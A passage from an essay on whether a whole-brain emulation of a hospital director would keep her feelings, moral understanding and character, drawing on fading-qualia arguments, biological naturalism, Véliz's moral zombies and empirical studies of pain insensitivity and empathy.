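A better objection is that a patient halfway through the operation doesn't have dim experiences. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, compares the patient to a bronze statue of Aristotle. Admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold while keeping the shape. At some point there is no fact about whether the statue is still a bronze, though it certainly isn't a bronze of anyone other than Aristotle.

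Suppose that conscious experience is a pattern of activity in brain tissue, as some biological theories hold. As surgeons replace Joe's neurons with chips, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes unclear whether the mixture of cells and chips still counts as a brain. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has his original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other, such as a faint pink one. He is therefore not a conscious person who is wrong about his experiences, because there is no fact about whether he is conscious. Later, he is definitely not conscious. His experience never fades, and we cannot truly say of any particular neuron that replacing it ended his consciousness.

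The reply also needs Mogensen's assumption that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of one brain-wide pattern. Without it, if the surgeons began with all the neurons that handle vision, one might expect the patient to lose her sight, keep her hearing and her headache, and still insist that she could see, which would be Joe's problem again. With it, as long as it is unsettled whether the whole pattern counts as brain activity, it is also unsettled whether any part of it is conscious.

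This view, called holism, is controversial, but Chalmers accepts a version of it. Some who reject it think that activity confined to the back of the brain can be conscious without the person being able to report it. This gives them another reason to doubt Chalmers, because it implies that healthy people can be ignorant of what they experience. Ned Block, the best-known defender of a biological theory, also objects to Chalmers's claim that nothing is wrong with Joe. Chalmers says this because Joe's organisation is normal, but whether normal organisation is enough is the question in dispute.

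Anyone who accepts Mogensen's response to the gradual-replacement argument must also accept that it can be neither true nor false that someone is in pain. Many philosophers can't make sense of this. Mogensen answers that consciousness presumably evolved in small steps, and that it is no easier to believe experience had a sharp first moment in the history of life. This answer is somewhat persuasive, and it leaves the gradual-replacement argument as a reason to take silicon minds seriously, but far from a proof that they are conscious. Mogensen's response doesn't show that silicon duplicates feel nothing, and Mogensen doesn't claim that it does.

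The patient's behaviour stays the same throughout. Both sides assume that the director with the silicon brain would still send the antibiotics north.

### What living tissue might add

Searle thought that feeling needs more than organisation. He wrote in 1980 that a set of water pipes could in principle have the same organisation as a brain but would not be conscious. Chalmers replies that it is just as surprising that a hundred billion neurons should be conscious, and yet they are. Searle's trapped patient loses her feelings but keeps her behaviour. Searle also considered that the chips might slowly paralyse her. Chalmers sets that case aside because his principle covers only duplicates that keep the original organisation, and a paralysed patient does not. The case would matter just as much to the minister, because she needs to know what the program in front of her will do.

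Searle called his position biological naturalism. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the name for a somewhat different claim, that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the errors. Some of these predictions are about the state of the body, and their main purpose is to keep it alive. A prediction about blood pressure works more like a thermostat setting than like a guess about the outside world. Seth thinks emotions feel good or bad because of this kind of regulation. Staying alive also depends on every cell, including neurons, continually rebuilding itself, which a computer doesn't do. Experience may therefore depend on living processes down to the level of the cell.

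In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Prediction certainly isn't, and although self-rebuilding is a better candidate, it is still a large step from saying that our feelings help to keep us alive to saying that only living things can feel. Seth presents his argument as a reason to doubt that computers could be conscious and doesn't claim to prove that they couldn't be.

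His criticism of gradual replacement is more concrete. Nitric oxide carries signals in the brain, but it spreads freely through cell membranes instead of passing along connections, so silicon parts would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons may also fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals, so their signalling is linked to their metabolism. If no chip can do everything a neuron does, surgeons can't carry out the operation Chalmers describes, and Chalmers's argument doesn't apply to anything anyone could build.

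Seth also draws on the idea of "mortal computation". A computer can run the same program on any suitable machine, but only because it uses energy to make sure every 1 stays a 1. Brains use so little energy that they probably don't work this way, in which case what they compute can't be separated from the tissue that computes it. This is good evidence about how brains work, but it doesn't show that a computer couldn't get the same results using more energy.

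The effect on the preservation argument depends on whether the omitted biology influences behaviour. If nitric oxide affects how the director's neurons fire, and so perhaps how patient she is, a program that omits it will behave differently from her as well as lack her feelings. Programmers could add equations for nitric oxide, and if these are accurate enough, the patient behaviour should return, but on Seth's view the feeling would not. He allows that a sufficiently accurate computer model could have, at least approximately, the intelligence of the brain it imitates, because intelligence is about what a system does, though he suspects that models might never capture some biological forms of intelligence. If the omitted biology has no causal effect, a program can behave exactly like the director without it, and only her feelings are at stake.

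Seth says that nothing gets wet inside a computer that models a rainstorm. He calls any such model a simulation, including what Sandberg and Bostrom would call an emulation. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* answers that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth accepts that a model of a computation can be a real computation. The dispute is over whether feeling pain is more like raining or more like adding, and these comparisons can't settle it.

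### An objection to anything that can be copied

In *AIs are not people*, Belrose (2026), a former AI researcher, gives a different reason for denying feelings to software. Belrose argues that nothing controlled by a program can be conscious, because programs can be copied, reset and repeated, whereas a living organism organises itself and can never go back to an earlier state. On this view a thing's history also matters, as it does with money, where a perfect forgery is still a forgery. The argument rules out feelings in programs but does not limit their behaviour. Belrose sets no limit on how intelligent they could become, and even thinks they could wipe out humanity and colonise galaxies.

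An upload is software that people could copy and restore from a backup, so the objection applies to it. But it's hard to see why being easy to copy should make something unable to suffer. If someone invented a machine that duplicated human beings atom by atom, we would still feel pain. The comparison with forgery is also weaker for an upload than for a chatbot. The director's character developed over a woman's lifetime rather than being designed, and an accurate scan would record it. Belrose worries that people might feel obliged to replace humanity with cheap and happy programs. That is a good reason to be careful about granting programs rights, but it has no bearing on whether they feel anything.

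### Whether an upload would want anything

Eric Mandelbaum, who argues against optimism about emulation, more directly challenges the assumption that a copy would behave like the original. He chiefly attacks the idea that copying a connectome is enough. He points out that this map of connections leaves out neuromodulation, which in the worm *C. elegans* affects every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make a person calm or excited within minutes, probably without altering any connections. Mandelbaum suggests that a copy made from the map alone might be a "sickly sloth" even though the original was energetic.

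This leaves two options. Functionalists, who think the mind is a matter of organisation, can say that the relevant organisation is finer than neurons. The modellers must then record far more, perhaps down to single molecules, and emulation no longer looks like a way to avoid having to understand the brain. The other option is that some form of the biological theory is true, in which case recording more detail won't help.

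Mandelbaum doesn't endorse the biological theory, but thinks it is one of the few serious theories of consciousness available. Part of the evidence for it comes from a 1960 experiment in which people briefly saw twelve letters in three rows of four. When asked to name as many letters as possible, they could name only three or four. But when a cue indicated one of the rows after the letters had vanished, they could name three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. They seem to have seen all twelve. Block concludes that people experience more than they can report, and therefore that experience can't simply consist in information being available to the rest of the mind. But the results with the cue also suggest that each letter was available for a moment, which is perhaps all a functionalist needs.

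The most original part of Mandelbaum's paper is about motivation. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so if uploads feel nothing, they may want nothing. In that case, they won't do anything unless somebody gives them a goal. They may not even have beliefs, since many theories define a belief partly by how it combines with desires to produce action. They would be like calculators that nobody knew how to operate. If this is right, the minister's program would sit idle rather than act as a cold administrator with the director's habits.

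This can't be true of a faithful emulation, though. The director's hand moves towards the telephone because neurons in her brain send signals to the muscles. If a program reproduces the causes of those signals, it will send them too, and a virtual or mechanical hand will move. The call would go through even if one refused to say that the emulation "wants" to make it. An upload that sat idle would be missing something that makes the director act. Mandelbaum's argument is therefore strongest against copies made from wiring alone. Zanichelli and colleagues require neuromodulation even in a minimal emulation, so they accept that wiring alone is not enough.

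### Whether morality needs a body

A last objection is that the argument considers only the brain, when it takes a whole person, with a body, to visit the sick or keep promises. McKeown argues in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings* that a being's abilities depend on its body and shape what it wants and values. He is writing about our obligations to artificial beings in general and doesn't discuss uploads.

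One of McKeown's examples is Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her*. She tells Theodore, the man who loves her, that she is also in love with hundreds of other people and is talking to thousands of other operating systems. She insists that this takes nothing away from her love for him, but he can't understand it. McKeown attributes this failure as much to their different physical make-up as to their different minds. The director gave up her evenings to keep her promise, "I'll be there for you". An upload that could hold a thousand conversations at once might find that promise much easier to make.

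McKeown mentions in passing that humans understand each other partly because they are vulnerable to similar threats, but this point could support a stronger objection. Mercy, courage and fairness in hard times are virtues of creatures that can fall ill, go hungry and die. Something that faces none of these dangers may not be fully a moral agent, however good its decisions are.

But the director acquired her values over decades in a vulnerable body, and the effects of those decades are in her brain. A woman paralysed in an accident doesn't lose her conscience. Mandelbaum also considers the practical problem a small roadblock at most, since anyone able to copy a whole brain could supply it with senses, means of movement and objects to deal with. Simulated senses don't make a program vulnerable, however. It might feel pain in its virtual joints and still know that the operators had a backup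 from last night. Such a program can't risk its life for patients as a doctor can in an epidemic, though it could still lose things it cares about, including the patients. A vulnerable body therefore seems necessary for some kinds of courage, but less clearly for concern. This leaves open how years without danger would affect the copy's character.

The body matters more for what others would owe the copy. McKeown describes a prisoner shackled to a wall, who is wronged partly because he can't act on his wishes. A conscious upload that had the director's wishes but could act on them only by allocating medicines would be in much the same position.

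### What could survive the scan

Behaviour and feeling can therefore come apart, at least in principle, and each combination calls for a different response.

| | Feeling preserved | Feeling lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour preserved** | The director's record is as good a guide to the copy as it was to her, in similar circumstances. The copy has the moral status of a person, so forcing it to work or deleting it could wrong it. | Her record still predicts what the copy will do, but it may not care about anyone. On most views it has no moral status. |
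| **Behaviour changed** | Her record is no longer a guide, and the copy should have no authority. It may be a confused or suffering person and is owed care. | Her record is no guide here either. The copy is a faulty program, and switching it off harms nobody except those who relied on it. |

Chalmers would put every faithful emulation in the upper left. By Belrose's argument, it belongs in the upper right, as does Searle's trapped patient. On Seth's view, an emulation on an ordinary computer is much more likely to belong in the right-hand column, and its row would depend on how much of the biology the programmers modeled. A copy made from wiring alone would probably belong in the bottom row, and on the right if the biological theory is true.

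If the copy behaves like the director and feels nothing, the minister could rely on it much as she relies on a good instrument, although philosophers disagree about whether a being without feelings can understand right and wrong at all. Kent says unconscious emulations would presumably have no ethical weight, and McKeown also ties moral status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. But Kent mentions people who think a being's value ultimately comes from how it processes information, and they would protect the copy whether or not it felt anything.

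If a copy could feel but no longer behaved as the director did, researchers might regard it as a failed run and delete it, when they had actually produced an injured patient. The fault might even stop it from telling them it was in pain.

The minister can observe behaviour, so tests can help her tell the rows of the table apart. They can't show her whether a copy that behaves exactly like the director also feels what the director felt. Chalmers says performing his switch experiment would be pointless, since the subject would report that nothing had changed. The minister could learn enough about the program to let it allocate the antibiotics without knowing whether it would be wrong to switch it off after the epidemic.

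## Whether moral understanding requires the capacity to feel pain

An upload that behaved like the hospital director but felt nothing would send the antibiotics to the same districts she would. Carissa Véliz's argument in *Moral zombies* (2021) implies that it still couldn't understand why the patients there should have them. Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, writes about algorithms rather than uploads, but her argument applies to anything that cannot feel.

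In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary exact duplicate of a person that has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity, protect the weak, and insult and betray people much as we do, but they never feel guilt, sympathy or anything else. She grants that we can imagine such creatures and that, like hurricanes, they could do a great deal of good and harm. But she denies that they would be moral agents, beings that can act for moral reasons and answer to others for what they do.

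Set out in steps, her argument runs roughly like this:

1. To understand what it means to inflict pain on someone, a being must know from experience what pain is like.
2. A being that feels nothing doesn't know this.
3. A being that feels nothing also can't value anything.
4. Acting for a moral reason requires both understanding the reason and valuing what is at stake.
5. Only beings that can act for moral reasons are moral agents.
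6. So a being that feels nothing is not a moral agent, however well it behaves.

The first two steps concern knowledge and the third concerns motivation. Either part would be enough for the conclusion, so a critic has to answer both.

Véliz illustrates the part about knowledge with a woman who asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie stops, but if it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it stopped for the reason she gave. Likewise, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy groceries treats the person's aching arms only as an instruction, because it doesn't know how aching arms feel and has no wish to relieve them.

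Véliz doesn't require anyone to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour and want to help her. People who have been through something similar may find this easier, but Véliz thinks it is enough to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like.

Like David Hume, she holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. When people consider doing something, they imagine what it would do to others and flinch or smile at the thought. An AI that felt nothing could have "values" only in the sense of a list of items with numerical weights.

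### Objections to Véliz's argument

The phrase "what it means to inflict pain" has two readings. On the first, a being understands it only if it knows how pain feels. Step 1 is then almost true by definition, but Véliz still has to show that moral understanding includes this knowledge. On the second, a being understands it if it knows what pain does to people: it keeps them awake, drives everything else from their minds and makes them beg for it to stop. These are surely most of the things the director considered when she decided who needed morphine first, and it is much less obvious that something without feelings couldn't learn them. A judge who has been deaf from birth can understand perfectly well why it is wrong to deafen someone, without knowing what music sounds like. (Véliz could reply that the judge knows how it feels to lose other things.)

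The choice between the two readings resembles the dispute between Hills and Sliwa. Hills lists abilities without mentioning feelings, whereas Sliwa emphasizes first-hand experience, which gives Véliz more support. But even if experience deepens moral understanding, it doesn't follow that there is none without it.

Functionalists about morality object more generally that a being is a moral agent, whatever it feels, if it responds correctly to moral reasons and changes its behaviour when people criticise it. Véliz replies that instructions are only stand-ins for moral reasons. A program with a rule against making people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and if its programmers added an exception for vaccines, it would go wrong in the next case they hadn't foreseen. Véliz also argues that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the designers and owners will escape blame, and locking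 up a robot would punish nobody.

The first answer works only against programs that fall short of human judgement. By definition, a moral zombie handles unforeseen cases as people do. A faithful upload would too, because it has the director's dispositions rather than a programmer's rules. The second answer gives the public a good reason to hold the minister responsible for any program she puts in charge, but it doesn't show that the program understands nothing. A hospital can be liable for a surgeon's mistake even though the surgeon is a moral agent.

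Véliz also replies to Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who defended what they called "mind-less morality" in 2004. They say an agent is accountable for any good or evil it causes, but responsible for it only if it also had the right intentions. Véliz answers that it makes no sense to call something a moral agent without being willing to praise or blame it. The dispute is partly about words. In Floridi and Sanders's sense, the minister's program would be an agent simply because its decisions do good or harm, and she still wouldn't know whether it understood those decisions.

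In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis that Véliz and Hills supervised, Semler (2025) argues, contrary to Véliz, that a moral agent need not be conscious. Semler proposes working out which capacities a moral agent needs and then asking whether a given being has them, regardless of its internal makeup. The thesis opens with an extraterrestrial who speaks English and deals with people normally, but whose brain might turn out to be made of gummy worms. Intuition is a poor guide to whether this visitor is a moral agent, and Semler thinks it is an equally poor guide to whether an AI is one.

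Semler nevertheless judges the AI systems of the time as harshly as Véliz does. According to the thesis, they have no mental states, no moral understanding and no real responsiveness to moral reasons. Semler argues that handing moral decisions over to them is wrong even if the results are reliable, because it turns what should be somebody's action into mere behaviour. Semler adds that even a moral agent could not play certain roles in the moral community if it wasn't conscious. The two philosophers would therefore agree about the language model that the minister turned down, or at least about its counterpart of early 2025. They would probably disagree about an upload that had all of the director's capacities but no feelings. On Semler's approach it could be a moral agent, whereas Véliz would regard it as an elaborate tool for which the minister must answer.

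### Vulcans

Semler writes about consciousness and Véliz about sentience, which is narrower. Chalmers separates the two with a thought experiment about beings that are conscious but feel no pleasure, pain or emotion. He calls them Vulcans, after the aliens in *Star Trek*, who suppress their emotions rather than lack them. A Vulcan doctor would see the red of the blood, hear the patient scream and follow a difficult diagnosis with full attention, but none of it would feel good or bad to her.

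Véliz allows that a Vulcan, a being that has experiences but feels no pleasure or pain, is conceivable, which is why she rests her case on sentience. A Vulcan fails both parts of her test because it doesn't know how pain feels and, in her view, can't value anything. If Véliz is right, the minister would have to know whether anything felt good or bad to the upload, since knowing that it was conscious wouldn't be enough.

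If Semler is right that a moral agent doesn't need to be conscious, then Véliz is wrong that it needs to feel pleasure and pain, because feeling them requires consciousness. But both could be wrong. Perhaps a moral agent has to be conscious but doesn't have to feel pleasure or pain, and a Vulcan, a conscious being that feels neither, would qualify.

The hard question is whether a Vulcan could care about anything. Suppose the Vulcan doctor spends ten years on a malaria vaccine. She refuses a better-paid job, and when a trial shows that her first version harms some infants, she starts again. It would be strange to say that nothing matters to her. Véliz would say that the doctor is only pursuing a goal, as a chess program does. Véliz gives this reply to people who say that advanced AI has "drives" to protect itself or gather resources. She argues that the word suggests a felt urge when there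 is only a design, and that an agent can change course for a reason only if it can feel moved by that reason.

Hume supports Véliz less than he seems to. He thought that action needs a desire as well as a belief, but he also thought that some desires, including benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that we know them better by their effects than by how they feel. If a desire can move someone to act when it is barely felt, it is hard to see why it couldn't do so without being felt at all. Véliz's claim is more plausible if she says only that human beings come to care about one another through feeling, since infants don't reason their way to affection. But that explains where human concern comes from without showing that concern could have no other source.

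The Vulcan case also bears on what people would owe an upload. Those who tie moral status to sentience must say that a Vulcan has no moral status. Chalmers finds this very hard to accept and thinks it would be wrong to kill a Vulcan.

### People born unable to feel pain

A few people have never felt physical pain, though no known person is a Vulcan. In congenital insensitivity to pain, an inherited disorder damages the small nerve fibres outside the brain that would normally carry pain signals. The neurologist Nicolas Danziger and two colleagues studied people with this condition in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). According to *Misery and Empathy*, a contemporary account by the blogger Neurocritic (2006), the study had 12 patients and a large comparison group. None of the patients grimaced or withdrew in response to long pinpricks, hard pinching, or temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees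 Celsius.

The researchers gave them three tests of how they judged other people's pain and a questionnaire about how strongly they tend to share other people's feelings.

| Test | What the patients had to go on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined situations, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller | A written description | No difference from the comparison group |
| Faces of people in pain | The expression | Very similar to the comparison group |
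| Videos of accidents, such as a gymnast's fall from a bar | The event, with no visible or audible reaction | Lower and more variable ratings of pain, and less distress at the sight |
| Emotional empathy questionnaire | Their own usual reactions | No difference from the comparison group |

So people who have never felt pain can know which things hurt and can see when someone is hurting, but they do worse when they have to estimate the pain from the injury alone. When they see a skateboarder fall flat on his back, they can't draw on a memory of how such a fall hurts. The written situations were mostly familiar, and anyone can learn from other people's complaints that dentists' drills hurt more than mosquito bites.

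The patients who scored higher on emotional empathy gave higher ratings of other people's pain, whether they were judging faces or accidents. In the comparison group, empathy scores and pain ratings were unrelated. Danziger and his colleagues concluded that people can empathize with pain without having a normal experience of it, but that they may greatly underestimate others' pain unless they are unusually empathetic. With 12 patients, a correlation must be about 0.58 or higher to be statistically significant, so the study could detect a strong relationship but not measure it accurately.

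Danziger's next study, in 2009, looked for the mechanism. A popular theory holds that people understand someone else's pain by re-enacting it in their own pain circuits. The main evidence is that two brain regions, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, become active both when a person is in pain and when she sees someone else in pain. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes how the team scanned 13 patients and 13 healthy people while they watched injuries to parts of the body and faces in pain. Both regions became active in the patients too. Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* reports that Danziger told a reporter the team had expected a huge difference between the groups and "saw the contrary".

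The activity in these regions can't have been a replay of remembered pain, because the patients had never felt any. Danziger's team suggests that it reflects how upsetting the sight was, since the same regions also respond to grief and social exclusion. A later case fits this caution about calling them pain regions. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a person who still found pain distressing after losing much of the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala on both sides of the brain.

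The groups did differ elsewhere. Only the patients' empathy scores rose with activity in midline brain regions that help people take another's perspective. Danziger thinks the patients have to work out how someone feels, perhaps by relating it to emotional pain of their own, and says that for them "it's far from automatic". *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions two other explanations: the insula and cingulate may respond to anything important, and a brain that never receives pain signals may develop differently. The scanner also couldn't measure the amygdala, which is important for emotion, because of interference from nearby bone.

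Later writers have summarised the same patients in nearly opposite ways. *The Anatomy of Suffering* cites them as people with blunted responses to the pain of others, while *Pain suffering and the self* cites them as people who feel distress at images of injury although they do not feel pain themselves. Each summary is partly right, because the patients' distress was weaker, but not absent, when they saw only the accident.

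This evidence refutes a strict version of step 1, that nobody can understand physical pain without having felt it, but it doesn't refute Véliz's version. She requires a general sense of what it is to suffer, which the patients have because they have felt loneliness, fear and grief. If Danziger is right, they rely heavily on that sense. Testing her version would require people who had never felt anything bad at all.

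### Painkillers and empathy

Researchers can dull a volunteer's current pain, though not erase her past experience of it, and test whether she responds less to other people's pain. In 2016, Dominik Mischkowski's team published experiments with acetaminophen (paracetamol), a common painkiller. The commentary *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes one in which healthy students took either 1,000 milligrams of the drug or a placebo, without knowing which, and then listened to short blasts of loud noise. Those who had taken the drug found the noise less unpleasant, thought it would be less unpleasant for others, and felt less distress and concern for people exposed to it.

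This looks like good evidence that people use their own pain to gauge other people's, but the drug's effect may not be specific to pain. *A Social Analgesic?* (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019) tested whether acetaminophen also reduces the pleasure people take in others' good fortune. The 114 participants read about men and women having happy experiences, and those on the drug shared in the happiness less (Ohio University, *OHIO study*, 2019). The drug may therefore dull emotions in general. This would fit Véliz's argument, which is about all feeling, better than the theory that we re-enact each other's pain.

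In studies published in 2015, Markus Rütgen, Claus Lamm and their colleagues at the University of Vienna used a placebo instead of a real painkiller. Participants took an inert pill that they believed was a strong painkiller. Many people feel less pain after taking such a pill, partly because the body releases its own opioids. Participants who felt less pain also reported less empathy for another person's pain. When the researchers added naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioids, both effects disappeared. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) acknowledge that all these placebo studies come from their own laboratory and that no other laboratory has yet replicated them.

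The laboratory's later results are mixed. In one preregistered experiment, 45 people had a placebo cream on the right hand that made painful stimuli there hurt less. If people judge an injury to someone's right hand by simulating the sensation in their own, the participants should have reacted less to pictures of injured right hands than to pictures of injured left hands. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* reports no such difference in their ratings or brain activity. People therefore seem to share the unpleasantness of another person's pain more than the sensation.

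The 2026 experiment tested naltrexone by itself. Participants took naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another. Both times they believed the pill was a contrast agent for the brain scanner, so their expectations couldn't affect the results. They then received electric shocks and watched another person, who was secretly working with the experimenters, appear to receive them too. Because naltrexone blocks the body's natural pain relief, Braunstein and colleagues predicted that the shocks would hurt more and that empathy would rise, but the ratings fell instead.

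| Rating by the 35 participants | Change under naltrexone (effect size) | Two-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|
| How painful the shock was for themselves | −0.43 | 0.016 |
| How unpleasant it was to watch the other person's shock | −0.36 | 0.043 |
| How painful the shock was for the other person | −0.21 | Not significant |

The effect size of 0.4, which is the average change divided by how much the change varied between people, is fairly modest. Braunstein and colleagues point out that participants' own pain and their discomfort at the other person's pain moved in the same direction, as one would expect if the two share a mechanism. But they made three comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. A standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.017, which the first result just meets and the empathy result does not. The drug also had no significant effect on how long people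 could keep a hand in cold water. It is fair to count this as weak support for a link between feeling pain and being upset by other people's pain, and as no support for the theory that predicted the opposite result.

These experiments give little evidence that people stop understanding what pain is. Participants rated painful shocks to the other person as far worse than painless ones with or without naltrexone, and the drug's effect was tiny compared with that difference. The main change was that the other person's pain bothered them less.

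Being less bothered may lead people to help less. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, gave 90 people 75 chances each to spare a stranger some of six electric shocks. Participants could remove one to five of the shocks by squeezing a handgrip at 30 to 70 per cent of their full strength. (The stranger was another of the experimenters' helpers and received no shocks.) The 45 people who had taken a placebo painkiller squeezed less hard than the 45 who hadn't, and chose to help less often when they could remove the fewest shocks.

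The study measured how hard participants actually worked to help a stranger, which is closer to concern for others than a rating on a scale is. It has two weaknesses. First, the placebo group didn't show significantly less empathy than the comparison group, so the earlier finding failed to replicate, although a further analysis attributed the drop in helping to how unpleasant people found the stranger's pain. Second, the researchers replaced participants who didn't respond to the placebo. They had planned this from the start, but the comparison group took no pill and wasn't screened in this way. People who are easily persuaded that a pill works may differ from others in how readily they help.

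### An upload that remembers pain

The operators of the hospital director's upload might switch off its capacity for pain out of kindness. It would still remember her broken wrist and the weeks she was ill.

Véliz's argument has no clear implication for this upload, because its two parts have different requirements. The part about knowledge seems to require only past experience of pain. A woman who goes blind at forty still knows what red looks like, and the upload might know in the same way what a broken wrist is like. The part about motivation requires a being that can feel now. If the operators removed only physical pain, and the upload could still be sad, anxious or fond of people, it would meet both requirements. It would even have an advantage over Danziger's patients, who have no memory of pain.

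In that case, the minister should expect a change of degree. The upload would know that infected wounds hurt and would recognise a patient in agony. It might somewhat underestimate the pain of people who don't show it, and perhaps make less effort to help them. The minister could check by showing the upload accidents and injuries without faces or cries, and comparing its ratings with any that the director made before the scan. A written test wouldn't be enough, because the patients did as well as everyone else on written descriptions.

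If the operators switched off all pleasure, pain and emotion, the upload would be a Vulcan with a human past. A student's examination essay, *Are current AIs moral agents?*, uses a similar case against Véliz. A man undergoes a treatment that permanently removes pleasure and pain, to follow Buddhist teaching. He eventually forgets every pleasant or painful moment, though he still knows that people seek pleasure and avoid pain. He keeps his principles but reasons badly from them, and assassinates an important official for the good of humanity. The essay argues that we would blame him, so he must be a moral agent even though he cannot feel pleasure or pain.

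Most people probably would blame him. But in the essay he also "feels bad" for people in pain, so he hasn't lost all feeling. Without that detail the example is less convincing, though it still suggests that a being might keep its moral understanding after losing its feelings. Because he formed his principles when he could still suffer, the example provides no evidence about whether a being could acquire that understanding without feelings.

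None of the experiments separates the feeling of pain from the processing of pain signals, which further limits what they show about uploads. In Danziger's patients the signals never arrive, and painkillers weaken the signals or the brain's response to them, so the processing changes along with the feeling. An upload that processed pain signals exactly as the director's brain did, but without feeling pain, would rate accidents as she did and squeeze the handgrip just as hard. No study of patients or painkillers gives any reason to expect otherwise. The evidence applies to uploads whose pain circuits are missing, faulty or switched off, which are also the ones whose behaviour the minister would have reason to worry about.

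### An upload that never felt anything

Suppose researchers emulate the brain of an infant too young to have meaningful memories, and raise the emulation in a virtual world. By design or by accident, nothing ever feels good or bad to it. It hears that pain is terrible, sees people go to great lengths to avoid it, and learns to predict when they will cry out.

Véliz's argument applies in full to this upload, which has no pain to remember and no grief or loneliness to use as a substitute. Danziger's most empathetic patients had felt grief and loneliness, so their success is weak evidence of how the upload would do. Someone who follows Hills could reply that the upload understands if it can correctly explain why an act is cruel and apply that explanation to cases nobody has taught it. Nobody knows whether it could do this without any feeling to guide it. The patients' trouble with the silent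 accidents is mildly discouraging, since in those cases they had no reactions from other people to go on.

For the minister, the lack of a history in the upload raised without feelings matters as much as its lack of feeling. The director's copy starts with twenty years of decisions behind it, so the minister can ask how much the change in its feelings has altered it. The upload raised without feelings has only its own record. Even if that record is good, the upload built it while someone could always tell it what hurt.

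## How small copying errors could change a person's moral character

A scan that missed one kind of receptor, or a model with a slightly wrong equation, might change how strongly a copy of the hospital director reacts to other people, without anyone intending it. People who write about emulation disagree about how much harm such errors would do.

Some people who want emulation to arrive before powerful AI think that an emulation that works at all will have roughly the right motives. A company that designs an AI system from scratch can cut corners on the system's aims, finish sooner, and still have something that works. Cutting corners on a brain copy would be harder, because the same neurons produce the person's abilities and her motives. These optimists accept that a copy might have something like brain damage, but they expect this to be less serious than a designer's mistakes.

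Pessimists expect the copy to work but to be a slightly different person. If its learning rules are a little wrong, the director's deputies would still recognise her, but her emotions and personality would have changed, much as if she had been taking a drug for years.

An emulation could run well and keep a person's intelligence but change their character, since neurologists have long known that the two don't always fail together. In an exchange quoted in Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both expect emulations to go rather suddenly from running badly to running well as the technology improves. This seems to favour the optimists, but Hanson and Yudkowsky were discussing the economic shock that working emulations would cause, not whether a person's character would survive copying.

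### Moment-to-moment dynamics and learning rules

A brain model needs two kinds of rules. Rules for moment-to-moment dynamics determine how a neuron in a given state responds to its inputs, over milliseconds. Learning rules govern plasticity, which is slower and occurs on several timescales. Heavy use can strengthen or weaken a synapse for a second or so. Longer-lasting changes in strength develop over minutes or hours, and neurons grow and lose connections over days and weeks.

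A neuron's output can be written most simply as y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where each x is an input and each w is the strength of its connection. The function f describes the moment-to-moment dynamics. A learning rule determines how much each w changes after the neuron has been active. A classic one is Δw = η × x × y, which strengthens a connection when its input and the neuron's output are active together, at a rate set by η.

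Most brain models omit the second rule and keep every w fixed. A copy of the director with frozen connections could answer a question and might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. But if the minister told it in the morning that floods had closed the northern road, it would need a written reminder by the afternoon. It could still admit its mistakes, as the director always did, but it couldn't learn from them.

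The nearest human comparison is people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure needed to form new memories of events. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave such patients dilemmas about harming one person to save several. The patients approved of the harm significantly less often than healthy people did, and their skin responses showed more emotional arousal. A frozen copy might not respond like these patients, because it would keep its hippocampus, which also helps people imagine scenes. Still, their answers are a reason not to assume that a mind's moral judgement would stay the same if it lost its memory.

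Adding learning brings the opposite danger, because a small error can grow. Suppose the director's reaction to hearing a patient in distress weakened by 0.5 per cent each time, and the copy's weakened by 1 per cent. After 200 patients, she would have about 37 per cent of her original reaction left, and the copy about 13 per cent. Real brains have ways of pulling extreme values back, so errors may not build up this steadily, but the modellers have to get those corrections right too.

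Researchers have little direct evidence about the rules by which synapses change. Lasting changes in a synapse depend on chains of chemical reactions, which genes are active and the making of new proteins, and hormones, sleep and stress affect all of these. To learn the rules directly, researchers would have to follow the same synapses in an intact brain for days, but the microscopes that show enough detail only work on dead tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues add that recordings of brain activity alone often can't determine a model's parameters, because different settings fit the same recording. They consider tracking neuromodulators even harder.

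The brain's moment-to-moment dynamics seem more delicate than pessimists think. Pessimists consider the learning rules the delicate part, because people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, whereas antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep alter mood and memory by acting on molecules. But a patient can think and speak perfectly well after an injury that has changed how she treats her family. The drugs Mandelbaum mentioned also work within minutes, which leaves little time for learning. If the moment-to-moment dynamics are this delicate, even a frozen copy could have the wrong character from its first minute.

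### Adults with damage to the prefrontal cortex

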